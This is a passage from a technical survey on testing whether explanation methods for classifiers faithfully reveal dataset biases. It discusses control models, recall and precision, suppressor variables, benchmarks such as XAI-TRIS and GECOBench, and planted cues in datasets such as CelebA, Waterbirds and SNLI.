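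The control must also keep the data fixed and change only the model. Suppose the tester instead trains the control on balanced data and gives the explanation method each model's training set. The method that only repeats associations reports 90 percent of the biases for the first dataset and perhaps 5 percent for the second. Its difference is 0.85, well above the faithful method's 0.51, although it never uses either model. If it receives the same data for both models, its difference is zero.

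One way to meet this condition is to train the control on the same data with a debiasing procedure, as FaceX did with FLAC. Another is to train it on other data but give the explanation method the same reference data and test inputs for both models. A plain heatmap depends only on the model and the test picture, so identical test pictures are enough.

Yang and Kim (2019) made an earlier comparison of this kind in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, then trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same 100,000 pictures. Removing the objects reduced the object classifier to guessing but did not lower the scene classifier's accuracy, which confirmed that the objects mattered far more to the object classifier. Their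 model contrast score is the average importance of the object's pixels for the object classifier minus the average for the scene classifier.

Yang and Kim argue against judging a method by the scene classifier alone, because a method that assigned zero importance to everything would appear perfect and because two methods may express importance on different scales. Their control keeps the pictures fixed but changes the labels, so a method that calculated associations between labels and objects would still pass. This is not a problem for the attribution methods they tested, which do not use the labelled dataset.

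A more recent experiment comes close to the case in which *f* equals *s*. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In a biased version of the data, 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In a balanced version, half of each did, and in a third version, none did. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. The score of the model trained on biased data fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the test watermarks were balanced, so the model had relied on them. The model trained on balanced data scored 0.89 in both cases.

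The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without a watermark. They divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. For every method, the presence of a watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been a clue to the class during training explained at most 3 percent. All five methods would have passed a recall test on the biased model alone, although they highlighted the watermark almost as strongly for models that had never learned to associate it with dogs.

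Some of that importance may be genuine. The balanced model could have used the watermark to correct for its effect on the picture beneath, and the model trained without watermarks performed slightly worse when they appeared (0.87 instead of 0.90), so they affected its output. Still, the biased model's large drop in performance suggests that it relied on the watermark much more than the others did, and the attributions barely reflected this. The models had different training sets, but this could only have helped a method that used those sets, so it does not explain why the attributions differed so little.

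### What recall leaves out

Recall does not count reports of biases that are not on the list. Subtracting a control score penalizes false reports of listed biases, but a method could still add fifty false reports of unlisted biases without lowering its score. Only a measure of precision would penalize those.

Recall counts only biases on the list. If a portrait classifier relies on the photographer's backdrop and nobody has recorded this, finding it doesn't raise a method's score. A list compiled from existing labels tends to contain biases people already suspected, so recall may be a poor measure of a method's ability to find unexpected ones, which is a main reason for using an explanation method.

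Recall also gives every bias the same weight. Suppose that changing the lipstick alters a model's output by 0.30 on average, while changing the glasses or the hat alters it by 0.02 each. A method that reports only glasses and hats finds two of the three biases, for a recall of 67 percent, but those two account for only 12 percent of the total effect (0.04 of 0.34). Weighting each bias by its effect would correct this, but the effects would have to be measured first.

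Overlapping biases are harder to score. If either lipstick or earrings are enough for a model to predict "woman", an explanation that names only one of them may be adequate. Faber and colleagues call this redundant evidence. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) notes that when several ground truths are valid, comparing an explanation with just one can understate its quality. It evaluates its own explanations without an answer key, by checking that the model assigns them to the intended class with a probability close to 1. Measuring reliance by changing one attribute at a time can also miss overlapping biases. Removing only the lipstick may leave the output unchanged because the earrings are still there, and vice versa. The test would then find no reliance on either, although removing both would change the prediction.

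### True to the model or true to the data

Everything so far assumes that an explanation should describe the model. Some researchers think it should be correct about the data instead. On that view, reporting a dataset bias that the model doesn't use may not be an error.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examined the dispute using Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. The calculation reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average effect on the expected output. It needs a rule for filling in the features not yet revealed. The interventional rule fills them in without regard to the revealed features, while the observational rule uses values that tend to occur with the revealed features in the data.

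For a linear model with weight β on feature *i*, the interventional credit is simply

$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where μ is the feature's average. A feature with zero weight gets zero credit. The observational rule can give it credit anyway, as Chen and colleagues found with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and left out body mass index. The observational values still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with features that the model used.

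Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. In one test, Chen and colleagues explained a model of loan defaults, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much more when they followed the interventional ranking. Changing a feature that the bank's model ignores would not help an applicant get a different decision.

The observational ranking did better in a test on gene activity in leukaemia patients. The researchers chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response from them, so they knew which genes determined it. They trained a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. At every position in the ranking, the observational values had recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist looking for genes to study wants to know about the whole group, not just the gene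 the model picked.

This gene test effectively measures recall, and the method that credits unused features scored highest. The researchers also raised the score by keeping the interventional rule but replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This recovered more of the 40 genes because the model used more of them, which is an increase in *q*.

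Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and that being true to the model is best for most uses of explanations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial and compares both kinds of Shapley values in its fairness tests.

### Suppressor variables

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that people who use explanations to check a model, make discoveries or choose treatments assume that an "important" feature is related to the outcome. They therefore ask that a method have the statistical association property, meaning that it gives importance only to features statistically associated with the label. Many popular methods lack this property because they can give importance to suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the label but help a model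 by removing noise from other features.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two features. The label *z* is +1 or −1. The first feature is the label plus noise, and the second is the noise alone:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = z.$$

If *z* is 1 and the noise is 0.7, the features are 1.7 and 0.7, and subtracting the second from the first gives the label exactly. The second feature is useless alone, but the best model gives it as much weight as the first, with the opposite sign. For a more general version of this example, Wilming and colleagues proved that gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to the suppressor. Both kinds of Shapley values do too, including the observational kind that Chen and colleagues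 call "true to the data".

A method called Pattern gives the noise no importance because it measures how each feature varies with the model's output. In the example, the output is the label, which is unrelated to the noise. Pattern and the few other methods that passed all use statistics of the data as well as the model.

The importance given to the suppressor is correct by the definition of reliance used so far. Lowering the second feature from 0.7 to 0.2 while holding the first fixed raises the model's output from 1 to 1.5. Haufe and colleagues would reply that such a change cannot happen in the world that produced the data, because less noise would lower both features and leave the output at 1. They give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age, in a population where normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading.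 Anyone told that "age is important" would probably conclude, wrongly, that the disease is related to age.

A model's reliance on a protected attribute can correct a bias in the data, which matters when judging discrimination. Suppose a hiring test scores women five points lower than equally able men. A model that adds five points to women's scores relies on sex to remove that bias. An auditor who checked only for reliance on sex would wrongly judge this model less fair than one that used the raw scores. Haufe and colleagues make this point about protected attributes in general, and say that the auditor has to know what role the attribute plays in the data.

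A pure suppressor cannot be on a list of known biases, because everything on the list is associated with the label. The dispute therefore has little effect on recall, but it can change precision, since reporting a suppressor is correct by one standard and false by the other. The statistical association property rules out giving importance to features that are not associated with the label, but it still allows a method to give importance to features the model does not use. The method that repeats the data's associations, with *f* = 0.9, therefore satisfies the property completely. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient, so they are not committed to calling such a method good.

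It is unclear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) states that their effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Two benchmarks for correctness about the data

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built a test from images of 64 by 64 pixels that contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. The answer key is the set of pixels the blocks cover. In two of the four tasks, the blocks have fixed positions and are either added to the background or multiplied with it. In the third, they move and rotate. In the fourth, every image has both blocks, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match. The backgrounds are independent noise for each pixel, smoothed noise, or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring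 pixels similar, so a background pixel can become a suppressor by helping a model estimate the noise under a block.

The researchers applied 16 explanation methods to three kinds of model, along with four baselines that never see the model: two edge detectors, random numbers, and the image itself. One of their measures is the share of all importance that falls on the answer key,

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in F} |e_i|}{\sum_{i} |e_i|},$$

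where *e* is the importance of a pixel and *F* is the set of pixels in the key. This resembles precision more than recall. The researchers chose it partly because a model may use only some of the informative pixels, and an explanation that highlights only those should not lose points.

In most cases the methods scored lower with smoothed backgrounds than with independent noise, as the researchers had predicted. No method was best in every case. With smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector scored higher than nearly all the methods when the blocks moved and rotated, and also when the class depended on both blocks. The researchers caution that the moving blocks were unusually conspicuous. Even so, the result shows that a method can score well on such a test without any information about the model.

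Scores may be lower with smoothed backgrounds because the methods highlighted pixels that the models ignored, or because the models used these pixels as suppressors and the methods correctly reported it. Clark and colleagues count both as errors because their standard is based on the data rather than on what the model used. The task with two blocks shows a limit of that standard. Each block is equally often bright and dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. The pixels belong in the key only because the designers built the classes from them.

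*GECOBench* (Wilming, Dox and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to text. The researchers took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each. In one dataset they changed all the gendered words, and in another only those that refer to the sentence's subject. The model has to identify the version, and the altered words are treated as the correct explanation. The measure is again the share of importance that the explanation method assigns to those words.

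The researchers tested eight methods on BERT, a language model pretrained on large collections of text, and on a small model trained from scratch. They also calculated a baseline from the covariance between words and labels, without using a model. No method reached this baseline on BERT, but on the small model, multiplying each input by its gradient came very close.

Retraining BERT's embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, raised the scores of several methods. When all gendered words had been changed, accuracy was nearly the same with and without this retraining (99.8 and 98.7 percent). Wilming and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the removal of gender stereotypes that BERT had learned earlier. If BERT had been using "kitchen" as a sign of a woman, a method that highlighted "kitchen" described the model correctly but received a lower score for it. They also mention suppressors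 as a possible cause of low scores. The benchmark cannot distinguish these causes from errors by the method, and the researchers note that not every explanation method is meant to be correct about the data.

In GECOBench, a baseline that does not use the model sets the upper limit on scores. This is consistent with judging explanations against the data, but it means the benchmark cannot test whether a method describes the model.

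### Which standard fits which purpose

The two standards are for different questions, and some users need to answer both. The table gives examples adapted from Chen and colleagues and Haufe and colleagues.

| User and purpose | Question | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A loan applicant wants a different decision | Which changes would alter this model's output? | Model |
| A developer wants to drop unused inputs | Which inputs does the model use at all? | Model |
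| A biologist wants genes to study | Which genes are associated with the response? | Data |
| A regulator suspects discrimination in hiring | Does the model use sex, and does it exploit a difference or correct for one? | Both |
| A physician suspects that a diagnosis rests on an artefact | Does the model use the feature, and is the feature part of the disease? | Both |

Someone who only wants to know which biases a dataset contains can usually count them without a model or an explanation, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with the doctors and nurses. The data standard is more useful when the associations are too complex to count. Haufe and colleagues mention diseases that depend on interactions among many genes, which a model might detect where classical statistics fail. For finding such associations, plain recall of known associations is a reasonable score, and an explanation method is not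 at fault if it reports an association that the model missed.

For someone inspecting a trained classifier for bias, the list of known biases already describes the data. The explanation needs to provide information about the model, and a method that only returns the list doesn't provide any.

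## Tests on unaltered datasets with documented biases

Many existing datasets have documented biases, so a tester can take the list from earlier work. These biases are also realistic, since most arose while people were collecting data for another purpose. However, nobody has ensured that the model relies on them, as FaceX's low rank for hair on ordinary CelebA illustrates.

### Tell-tale words in inference data

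In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers received photo captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers' habits reveal many of the correct labels. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses without the premises. It should have had to guess, but it labelled 67.0 percent of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset drawn from more varied texts, it reached 53.9 and 52.3 percent on the two test sets,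 where always choosing the most common label gives about 35 percent.

To find the words responsible, they calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word and label,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)},$$

which is high when word *w* and label *c* occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. Entailed hypotheses favour general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", because replacing "dog" with "animal" is an easy way to write something that must be true. The example in the workers' instructions did exactly this. "Sleeping" is a sign of contradiction because it contradicts any activity, and "cat" probably is because so many of the captions describe dogs. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts.

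Gururangan and colleagues then tested three strong models that read both the premise and the hypothesis. They called a test example "easy" if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" otherwise. On SNLI, the models scored 92 to 93 percent on the easy examples and 69 to 73 percent on the hard ones, and they concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The drop fits that conclusion, but fastText gets every hard example wrong by definition, so a model that gets 70 percent of them right must be using a good deal of information besides fastText's clues. The easy examples may also be easier for other reasons. Some artifacts are also legitimate evidence, such as the word "animal" in the hypothesis when the premise mentions a dog. The list therefore shows which words go with which labels in SNLI, but not how much any model relies on each word.

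### Ranking the tell-tale words

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, used this list to compare two ways of scoring the importance of words. Both remove one word at a time. The usual version, confidence leave-one-out, measures how far the model's probability for its predicted label falls:

$$g(w_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the input without word *i*. Their own version, conformity leave-one-out, replaces the probability with a measure based on the training data. It finds the training examples whose internal representations are most similar to the input's, 75 at each layer, and calculates the share that belong to the predicted class. A word is important if this share falls when the word is removed.

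For each label, they took the top five words found by Gururangan and colleagues and averaged each word's importance rank over the validation examples with that label. Rank 1 is the most important. The table below shows their figures averaged over the five words.

| Label | Words | Mean rank, conformity | Mean rank, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | 3.0 | 4.3 |
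| Neutral | tall, first, competition, sad, favorite | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, no, tv, cat | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 words higher than the other method did, and both methods always ranked "nobody" first. Wallace and colleagues cautiously infer that conformity is better at diagnosing a model's biases and may help people identify undesirable biases the model has learned.

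The inference assumes that their model relies on these words as much as the higher ranks imply, but they did not test this. Confidence leave-one-out provides some evidence, because it measures reliance almost directly. Its average rank for "no" was 5.74, so removing "no" typically lowered the model's confidence less than removing several other words did. Unless other words in the sentence provided the same evidence as "no", the model was not relying much on it, and the low rank was correct.

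Wallace and colleagues would object that a network's confidence is a poor guide, because networks can be highly confident even about meaningless input. That is a good reason to distrust confidence as a measure of uncertainty, but an explanation of what drives a classifier's output has to describe that output, however badly calibrated it is. Conformity describes a different classifier, which shares the network's layers but predicts from the nearest training examples. The two classifiers are almost equally accurate on SNLI (81.0 and 81.2 percent) but may rely on different words, in which case both rankings could be right.

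Another of their experiments has the same ambiguity. They inserted "terribly" before words of praise in 66 positive film reviews, as in "terribly impressive". Confidence leave-one-out almost always ranked it as the most negative word or close to it, while conformity did not. They count this against the confidence method, since a reader would understand the phrase as praise. However, the ranking means that the model became more confident that a review was positive when "terribly" was removed. The model apparently treated the word as negative even in these phrases, so the confidence method's ranking was correct.

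Methods that ignore the model can also score well on agreement with the list. Ranking the words of each hypothesis by their PMI with the label would put the listed words first nearly every time, and would beat both methods without training a model. Conformity may have gained some of its advantage this way, because it uses the training examples, although through the model's representations.

"Outside" ranked 4.08 with conformity and 4.80 with confidence, which is about what chance would give if the ranking covered only the hypothesis. A random word in a seven-word sentence would rank fourth on average, and 60 percent of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI have seven words or fewer. A control model would be a more useful comparison than chance. Wallace and colleagues could have trained a second model on data in which "sleeping" was equally common under all three labels. If the word had ranked as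 less important in that model, this would have shown that conformity responds to what a model has learned.

### Looking only at errors that follow the bias

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model used an artifact, because the meaning of the sentences leads to the same answer. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by looking only at wrong answers. They tested for lexical overlap, a documented bias in MultiNLI. Hypotheses that reuse the premise's words tend to be entailed, so a model may learn to answer "entailment" whenever the words recur. They trained a BERT-based classifier on 10,000 MultiNLI examples and applied it to 1,000 pairs from HANS, a test set that other researchers had built to expose this shortcut. One pair has the premise "The banker is in a tall building" and the hypothesis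 "The banker is tall". They then explained the cases in which the model wrongly answered "entailment".

A made-up example shows how much this choice helps. Suppose that a model bases half of its predictions on overlap and half on meaning. On pairs with overlap, the overlap-based predictions are "entailment" 95 percent of the time, and the meaning-based predictions are correct 80 percent of the time. If the hypothesis is entailed and the model answers "entailment", the probability that it used overlap is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54 percent, hardly more than the initial 50 percent. If the hypothesis is not entailed and the model gives the same answer, the probability is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 83 percent. Selecting these errors thus raises *q*, the share of cases in which the model relies on the known bias, so a miss is more likely to be an error in the explanation.

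An ordinary heatmap cannot show that a model relies on word overlap in HANS, because every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise and any highlighted word would seem correct. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore highlighted words in the training data instead. Their method, training-feature attribution, retrieves the training examples that most influenced a prediction and marks the words responsible for that influence. An explanation succeeded if the top word appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis of the retrieved example. A version that retrieved examples by their similarity to the test pair and marked words using gradients succeeded in 71.6 percent of cases. A version that used an estimate of influence instead of similarity succeeded in 37.9 percent, and random choice succeeded in 16.7 percent.

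These rates are well above chance, but selecting examples by similarity may inflate them. The training examples most similar to a HANS pair probably have high word overlap too, so even a randomly chosen word in them would often count as a success. A shared word is also only a hint of the bias, so a user still has to notice what the highlighted words have in common. Finally, the researchers only presume that overlap caused the errors. The model might also favour "entailment" when a sentence contains no negation, for instance.

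Pezeshkpour and colleagues used another dataset, IMDB film reviews, and confirmed that the model relied on the bias before they tested the explanations. Some of the reviews contain a numerical rating, which gives away whether the review is positive. They edited the ratings in 100 test reviews. Removing the rating reversed 9 percent of the predictions, inverting it (turning a 1 into a 9, for example) reversed 34 percent, and replacing it with the most misleading extreme reversed 38 percent. They then measured how often an explanation's top five words included a number from 1 to 10. The rate was 64 percent for plain gradients, 78 percent for Integrated Gradients and 99 percent for the best version of training-feature attribution.

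A rating can affect the model's confidence without reversing its prediction, so the gap between 38 and 99 percent does not prove that the best version made false reports. But a method that listed a number for every review would have scored 100 percent. A stricter test would have compared the reviews whose predictions changed with those whose predictions did not, since a faithful method should report the rating more often for the first group.

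### From a classifier's behaviour to keywords

Several recent methods for images report biases in words, which avoids the problem of interpreting a bright patch on a heatmap. Their developers usually test them on CelebA and Waterbirds. For CelebA, the label this time is blond hair and the unwanted attribute is gender, since most of the blond people in the dataset are women. For Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Later researchers use Waterbirds unaltered, but its creators planted the bias by pasting birds onto backgrounds so that 95 percent of the waterbirds in the training set are over water and 95 percent of the landbirds are on land.

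B2T, which Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, introduced, also starts from errors. It works in three steps:

1. It collects the images of a class that the classifier got wrong, and a captioning model describes each one.
2. It extracts the words that are typical of these captions.
3. It scores each word with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image.

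The score of word *a* is its average similarity to the wrongly classified images minus its average similarity to the correctly classified ones:

$$s(a) = \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}}).$$

A word that describes both groups equally well scores about zero. For waterbirds, "bird" scores −0.09 and "bamboo forest" scores 3.61, and "forest" and "woods" also score high. For landbirds, the high-scoring words are "beach" and "water". For blond hair, the keyword is "man", which scores 1.06, just above the cut-off of 1.0 that Kim and colleagues use to select keywords. These keywords name the opposite of the bias because they describe the images on which the shortcut fails.

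The highest-scoring keyword for landbirds is "seagull" (3.10), although a seagull is a waterbird. The captioner probably mislabeled landbirds over water as seagulls, and CLIP also matched those images to the word. If so, both models relied on the same association between water and waterbirds as the classifier. The keyword still points towards water, but it shows that a helper model can add its own biases to an explanation.

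*Say My Name* (Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues, 2024) uses the images the classifier assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly. A large vision-language model captions these images, and a text encoder turns the captions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. The method averages the embeddings for each class, subtracts the average over all classes, and ranks frequent caption words by their similarity to the result. It listed "sea" and "ocean" for waterbirds, "tree" and "forest" for landbirds, and "woman", "makeup" and "lipstick" for blond hair.

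The averaging gives the correct and the wrong images equal weight, which keeps the method from merely repeating the data. If a classifier ignores the background, 95 percent of the birds it correctly calls waterbirds are over water, as are 5 percent of the landbirds it mistakes for waterbirds, for an average of 50 percent. The average for the images it calls landbirds is also 50 percent, so the subtraction cancels out the water. If the classifier uses only the background, nearly everything it calls a waterbird is over water, and the word "water" remains after the subtraction. In practice, the cancellation depends on whether the captions mention the background and on how typical the ten correct images chosen for each class are.

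Ciranni and colleagues also tested whether their classifiers did worse on images that contradict the biases. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 95.7 percent when the background matched the bird and 47.1 percent when it did not. On CelebA, accuracy was 92.8 percent on images that fit the bias and 68.1 percent on those that contradicted it. The Waterbirds gap would be hard to explain if the classifier ignored the background. The CelebA gap is less conclusive, since blond hair may be harder to recognise on men, who tend to wear it shorter.

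### Descriptions from generated images

Two newer methods describe a classifier without a dataset. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words that make an image generator draw pictures that the classifier scores highly for a chosen class. A language model fills the gap in "a picture of a ...", the generator draws the picture, and the method uses the classifier's response to adjust the choice of word. Four runs produced "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. For blond hair they produced "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", and only "woman" and "girl" refer to gender.

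Unlike DEXTER, which needs the classifier's gradients, *UNBOX*, by Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), needs only its output probabilities. One language model criticises the current prompt based on the latest score, and another rewrites it. Whenever a generated picture gets a high score, a vision-language model lists five things in it, and the most frequent become the description of the class. For Waterbirds, these included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

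Image generators have biases too. Given a prompt for a duck, a generator would probably draw it on water. A classifier that recognised ducks only by their bills would still give the picture a high score, and UNBOX would then list "water" even though the classifier ignored it. DEXTER's result for waterbirds is better evidence because the prompt "a picture of a sea" does not mention a bird. Its result for blond hair is weaker evidence. If the generator tends to draw women with blond hair, a classifier that used only the hair would still give a high score to images generated from "a picture of a woman".

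The main numerical score for B2T, DEXTER and UNBOX on these datasets is the worst-group accuracy of a new classifier trained to correct the bias, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The researchers use CLIP and the words from each method to sort the training images into groups, such as blond men and blond women. They then train the classifier with a procedure that minimises the highest error among the groups.

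| Source of the groups | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| True group labels | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| B2T | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DEXTER | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| UNBOX | 90.0% | 88.6% |

The repair works, but all three methods are within 1.3 points of training with the true labels, so the test can barely distinguish them. The score also depends only on the words a method produces, not on how it found them. Someone who had read about CelebA could have achieved much the same result by typing "man" and "woman" into CLIP, without running the original classifier.

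DEXTER can also write a full report on a classifier's biases. Carnemolla and colleagues evaluated these reports on two classifiers that predict whether a person is in their twenties or fifties. They trained one on balanced data from FairFace and planted a bias in the other by training it on a version with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. People who had been told about the biases gave the reports an average rating of 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model also rated them. The researchers then measured how similar each report was to one written in the same way from the training images, and the average similarity was 0.90. However, two reports with the same template and writer might be similar even if they described different classifiers. None of these scores is a count of the biases that a report names.

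### The problem of famous biases

CelebA's association between blond hair and women has appeared in so many papers that a language model may well have learned about it in training. When asked to explain a hair classifier trained on CelebA, the model can name gender without any evidence from the classifier. Vision-language models can introduce the same association less directly, from the pictures and captions they were trained on.

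Kim and colleagues ran the best control in these studies for the general knowledge built into the helper models. They applied B2T to an ordinary classifier and to one debiased using the true group labels. For blond hair, "man" disappeared from the keywords of the debiased classifier. General knowledge about blond women can't alone explain this change, since the captioner and scoring model were the same for both classifiers.

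The control was less successful on Waterbirds. "Bamboo" disappeared, but "forest" fell only from 2.27 to 1.97 and "seagull" from 3.10 to 1.85, both still well above the cut-off of 1.0. A tester who asked only whether B2T had found the background bias would therefore answer yes for both classifiers. The debiased classifier may have kept some of the bias, but the score would be high even if very little remained, because it compares averages and does not depend on the number of errors. A classifier that made a tenth as many errors, with the same mix of backgrounds among them, would get the same score.

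DEXTER's age classifiers provide a smaller control. The report on the biased classifier's younger class mentions that men may be overrepresented, while the report for the balanced classifier finds no significant bias. This difference is correct, but the first report puts more emphasis on biases in skin tone and facial features, which the researchers had not planted. In separate tests on everyday objects and animals, DEXTER still found features of the right class when its search started from a misleading word, such as "lion" for a tiger classifier. Adding the main feature named in each report to the prompt for new pictures also raised the classifier's score. Both results suggest that the descriptions depend on the classifier to some extent, but neither test involves a well-known bias.

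Say My Name's tests on CelebA and Waterbirds include no debiased classifier for comparison. Carnemolla and colleagues describe none for UNBOX on these datasets either, even though a language model writes UNBOX's prompts and the starting prompt for CelebA is "a picture of a celebrity".

Using biases that nobody has published avoids the problem, but the tester then has no list of known biases to compare against and has to verify each finding on the model. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this with a classifier of offensive tweets. Training-feature attribution pointed to several words and symbols that they had not expected, so they hid each one to see how many predictions changed. Hiding "white" changed 33.3 percent of the predictions and hiding "!" changed 7.6 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for a random word. This confirms that the classifier relied on them. The reliance on "white" may not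 be a fault, however, because the method also pointed to "trash", and "white trash" is an insult.

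## Tests with planted biases

On an unaltered dataset, a tester knows which biases are present but not which of them the model uses. Planting a bias gives the tester more control over what the model uses. The tester chooses the cue, decides how often it appears with each label, and can arrange the data so that a model that ignores the cue does badly. Scoring is also easier because the tester knows exactly which pixels or words make up the cue. And a language model can't have read about a newly invented cue, as it may have read about blond hair in CelebA.

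The designs differ mainly in how well a model can perform without the cue. All those described here use classifiers. Researchers have also planted triggers known as trojans and trained hidden rules into language models, mostly for tests with people and automated investigators.

### Selecting and deleting examples

The simplest way to plant a bias is to select examples, as *FaceX* did to get its 99 percent correlations. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained a smile classifier on CelebA images selected so that everyone who smiled had blond hair or bangs, and everyone else had dark hair and no bangs.

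The explanation method DISSECT generates counterfactual portraits. A generator receives a portrait, a target probability and the number of a "concept". It learns to redraw the portrait so that the classifier gives the target probability for a smile. A second network compares the portraits before and after and is trained to identify which concept was used. The generator is penalized when this network fails, so each concept comes to produce a different change. A third network penalizes unrealistic pictures. With two concepts, one mainly turned the hair blond and the other added bangs. An earlier method, which the researchers had extended to two concepts without the second network's penalty, made the same change for both.

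The smile was still visible in every portrait, so the classifier could have been accurate without using the hair. It put 99.2 percent of the generated portraits on the intended side, which is some evidence that it did use the hair. But a portrait would also pass this check if the generator had slightly changed the mouth along with the hair. The researchers show the two recovered biases in example portraits but do not compute a recall score. They also set the number of knobs to two, the number of planted biases.

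Ghandeharioun and colleagues created another dataset, with more than 2,600 synthetic pictures of skin lesions. A lesion counts as melanoma if it is asymmetrical, has jagged borders, has more than one colour or is large. Surgical markings appear more often next to melanomas. DISSECT found the markings among the features that affected the classifier. Here too, the classifier could have predicted the label without them, because the four genuine signs fully determine it.

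A third test, with computer-drawn shapes, gives much stronger evidence that the classifier uses the cues. An image belongs to the positive class if the object is red or the floor is cyan, and no other feature affects the label. The classifier was always right, so it must have used both colours. DISSECT found both, while both knobs of the earlier method found the same colour.

Deleting examples can also plant a bias. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a set of film review sentences. They then trained BERT on the rest and checked whether it had learned to treat "movie" as a sign of a positive sentence. Its accuracy on test sentences with "movie" was 47.5 percent, no better than guessing.

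Idahl and colleagues describe such a cue with three quantities. Its applicability $a_d$ is the number of examples that contain it, and its coverage is the share of the dataset that these make up. Its productivity is the share of them that have the most common label:

$$c_d = \frac{a_d}{|X|}, \qquad p_d = \frac{\max_c\, a_{d,c}}{a_d},$$

where *X* is the dataset and $a_{d,c}$ is the number of examples with cue *d* and label *c*. After the deletion, "movie" had a productivity of 100 percent, although its coverage was below 3.3 percent.

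They also set out what makes a good planted cue. A model must be able to adopt it, so it should be common enough to learn from and either simpler or much more productive than the cues already in the data. It must also suit the type of model, since a classifier that only counts words can't learn a cue based on word order. The cue should also look natural. Results from an obviously artificial one may not apply to real data, and anyone could spot it by reading a few examples, without an explanation. Other researchers had inserted "text" or "video" at random places in each sentence to indicate its label, which made the sentences ungrammatical. Deleting the negative sentences with "movie", by contrast, leaves all the others as people wrote them.

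The low coverage makes scoring harder. If a tester explains 20 random sentences, the probability that at least one contains "movie" is at most 1 − 0.967²⁰, or about 49 percent. A recall score based on such a sample would depend as much on which sentences were drawn as on the explanation method.

### Adding a cue to the inputs

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) planted a bias in a set of speech recordings labelled happy, angry, sad or neutral by mixing one of 40 coughs into each happy recording at a random point. The classifier's area under the ROC curve for "happy" was 0.761 with the original recordings and 0.943 with the coughs.

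The two versions differ only in the coughs, so the classifier must have used them to achieve most or all of the gain. This network achieved 0.761 without coughs, but another network might get more out of the voices. The result therefore shows that the classifier relied considerably on the coughs, though it may also have used the voices.

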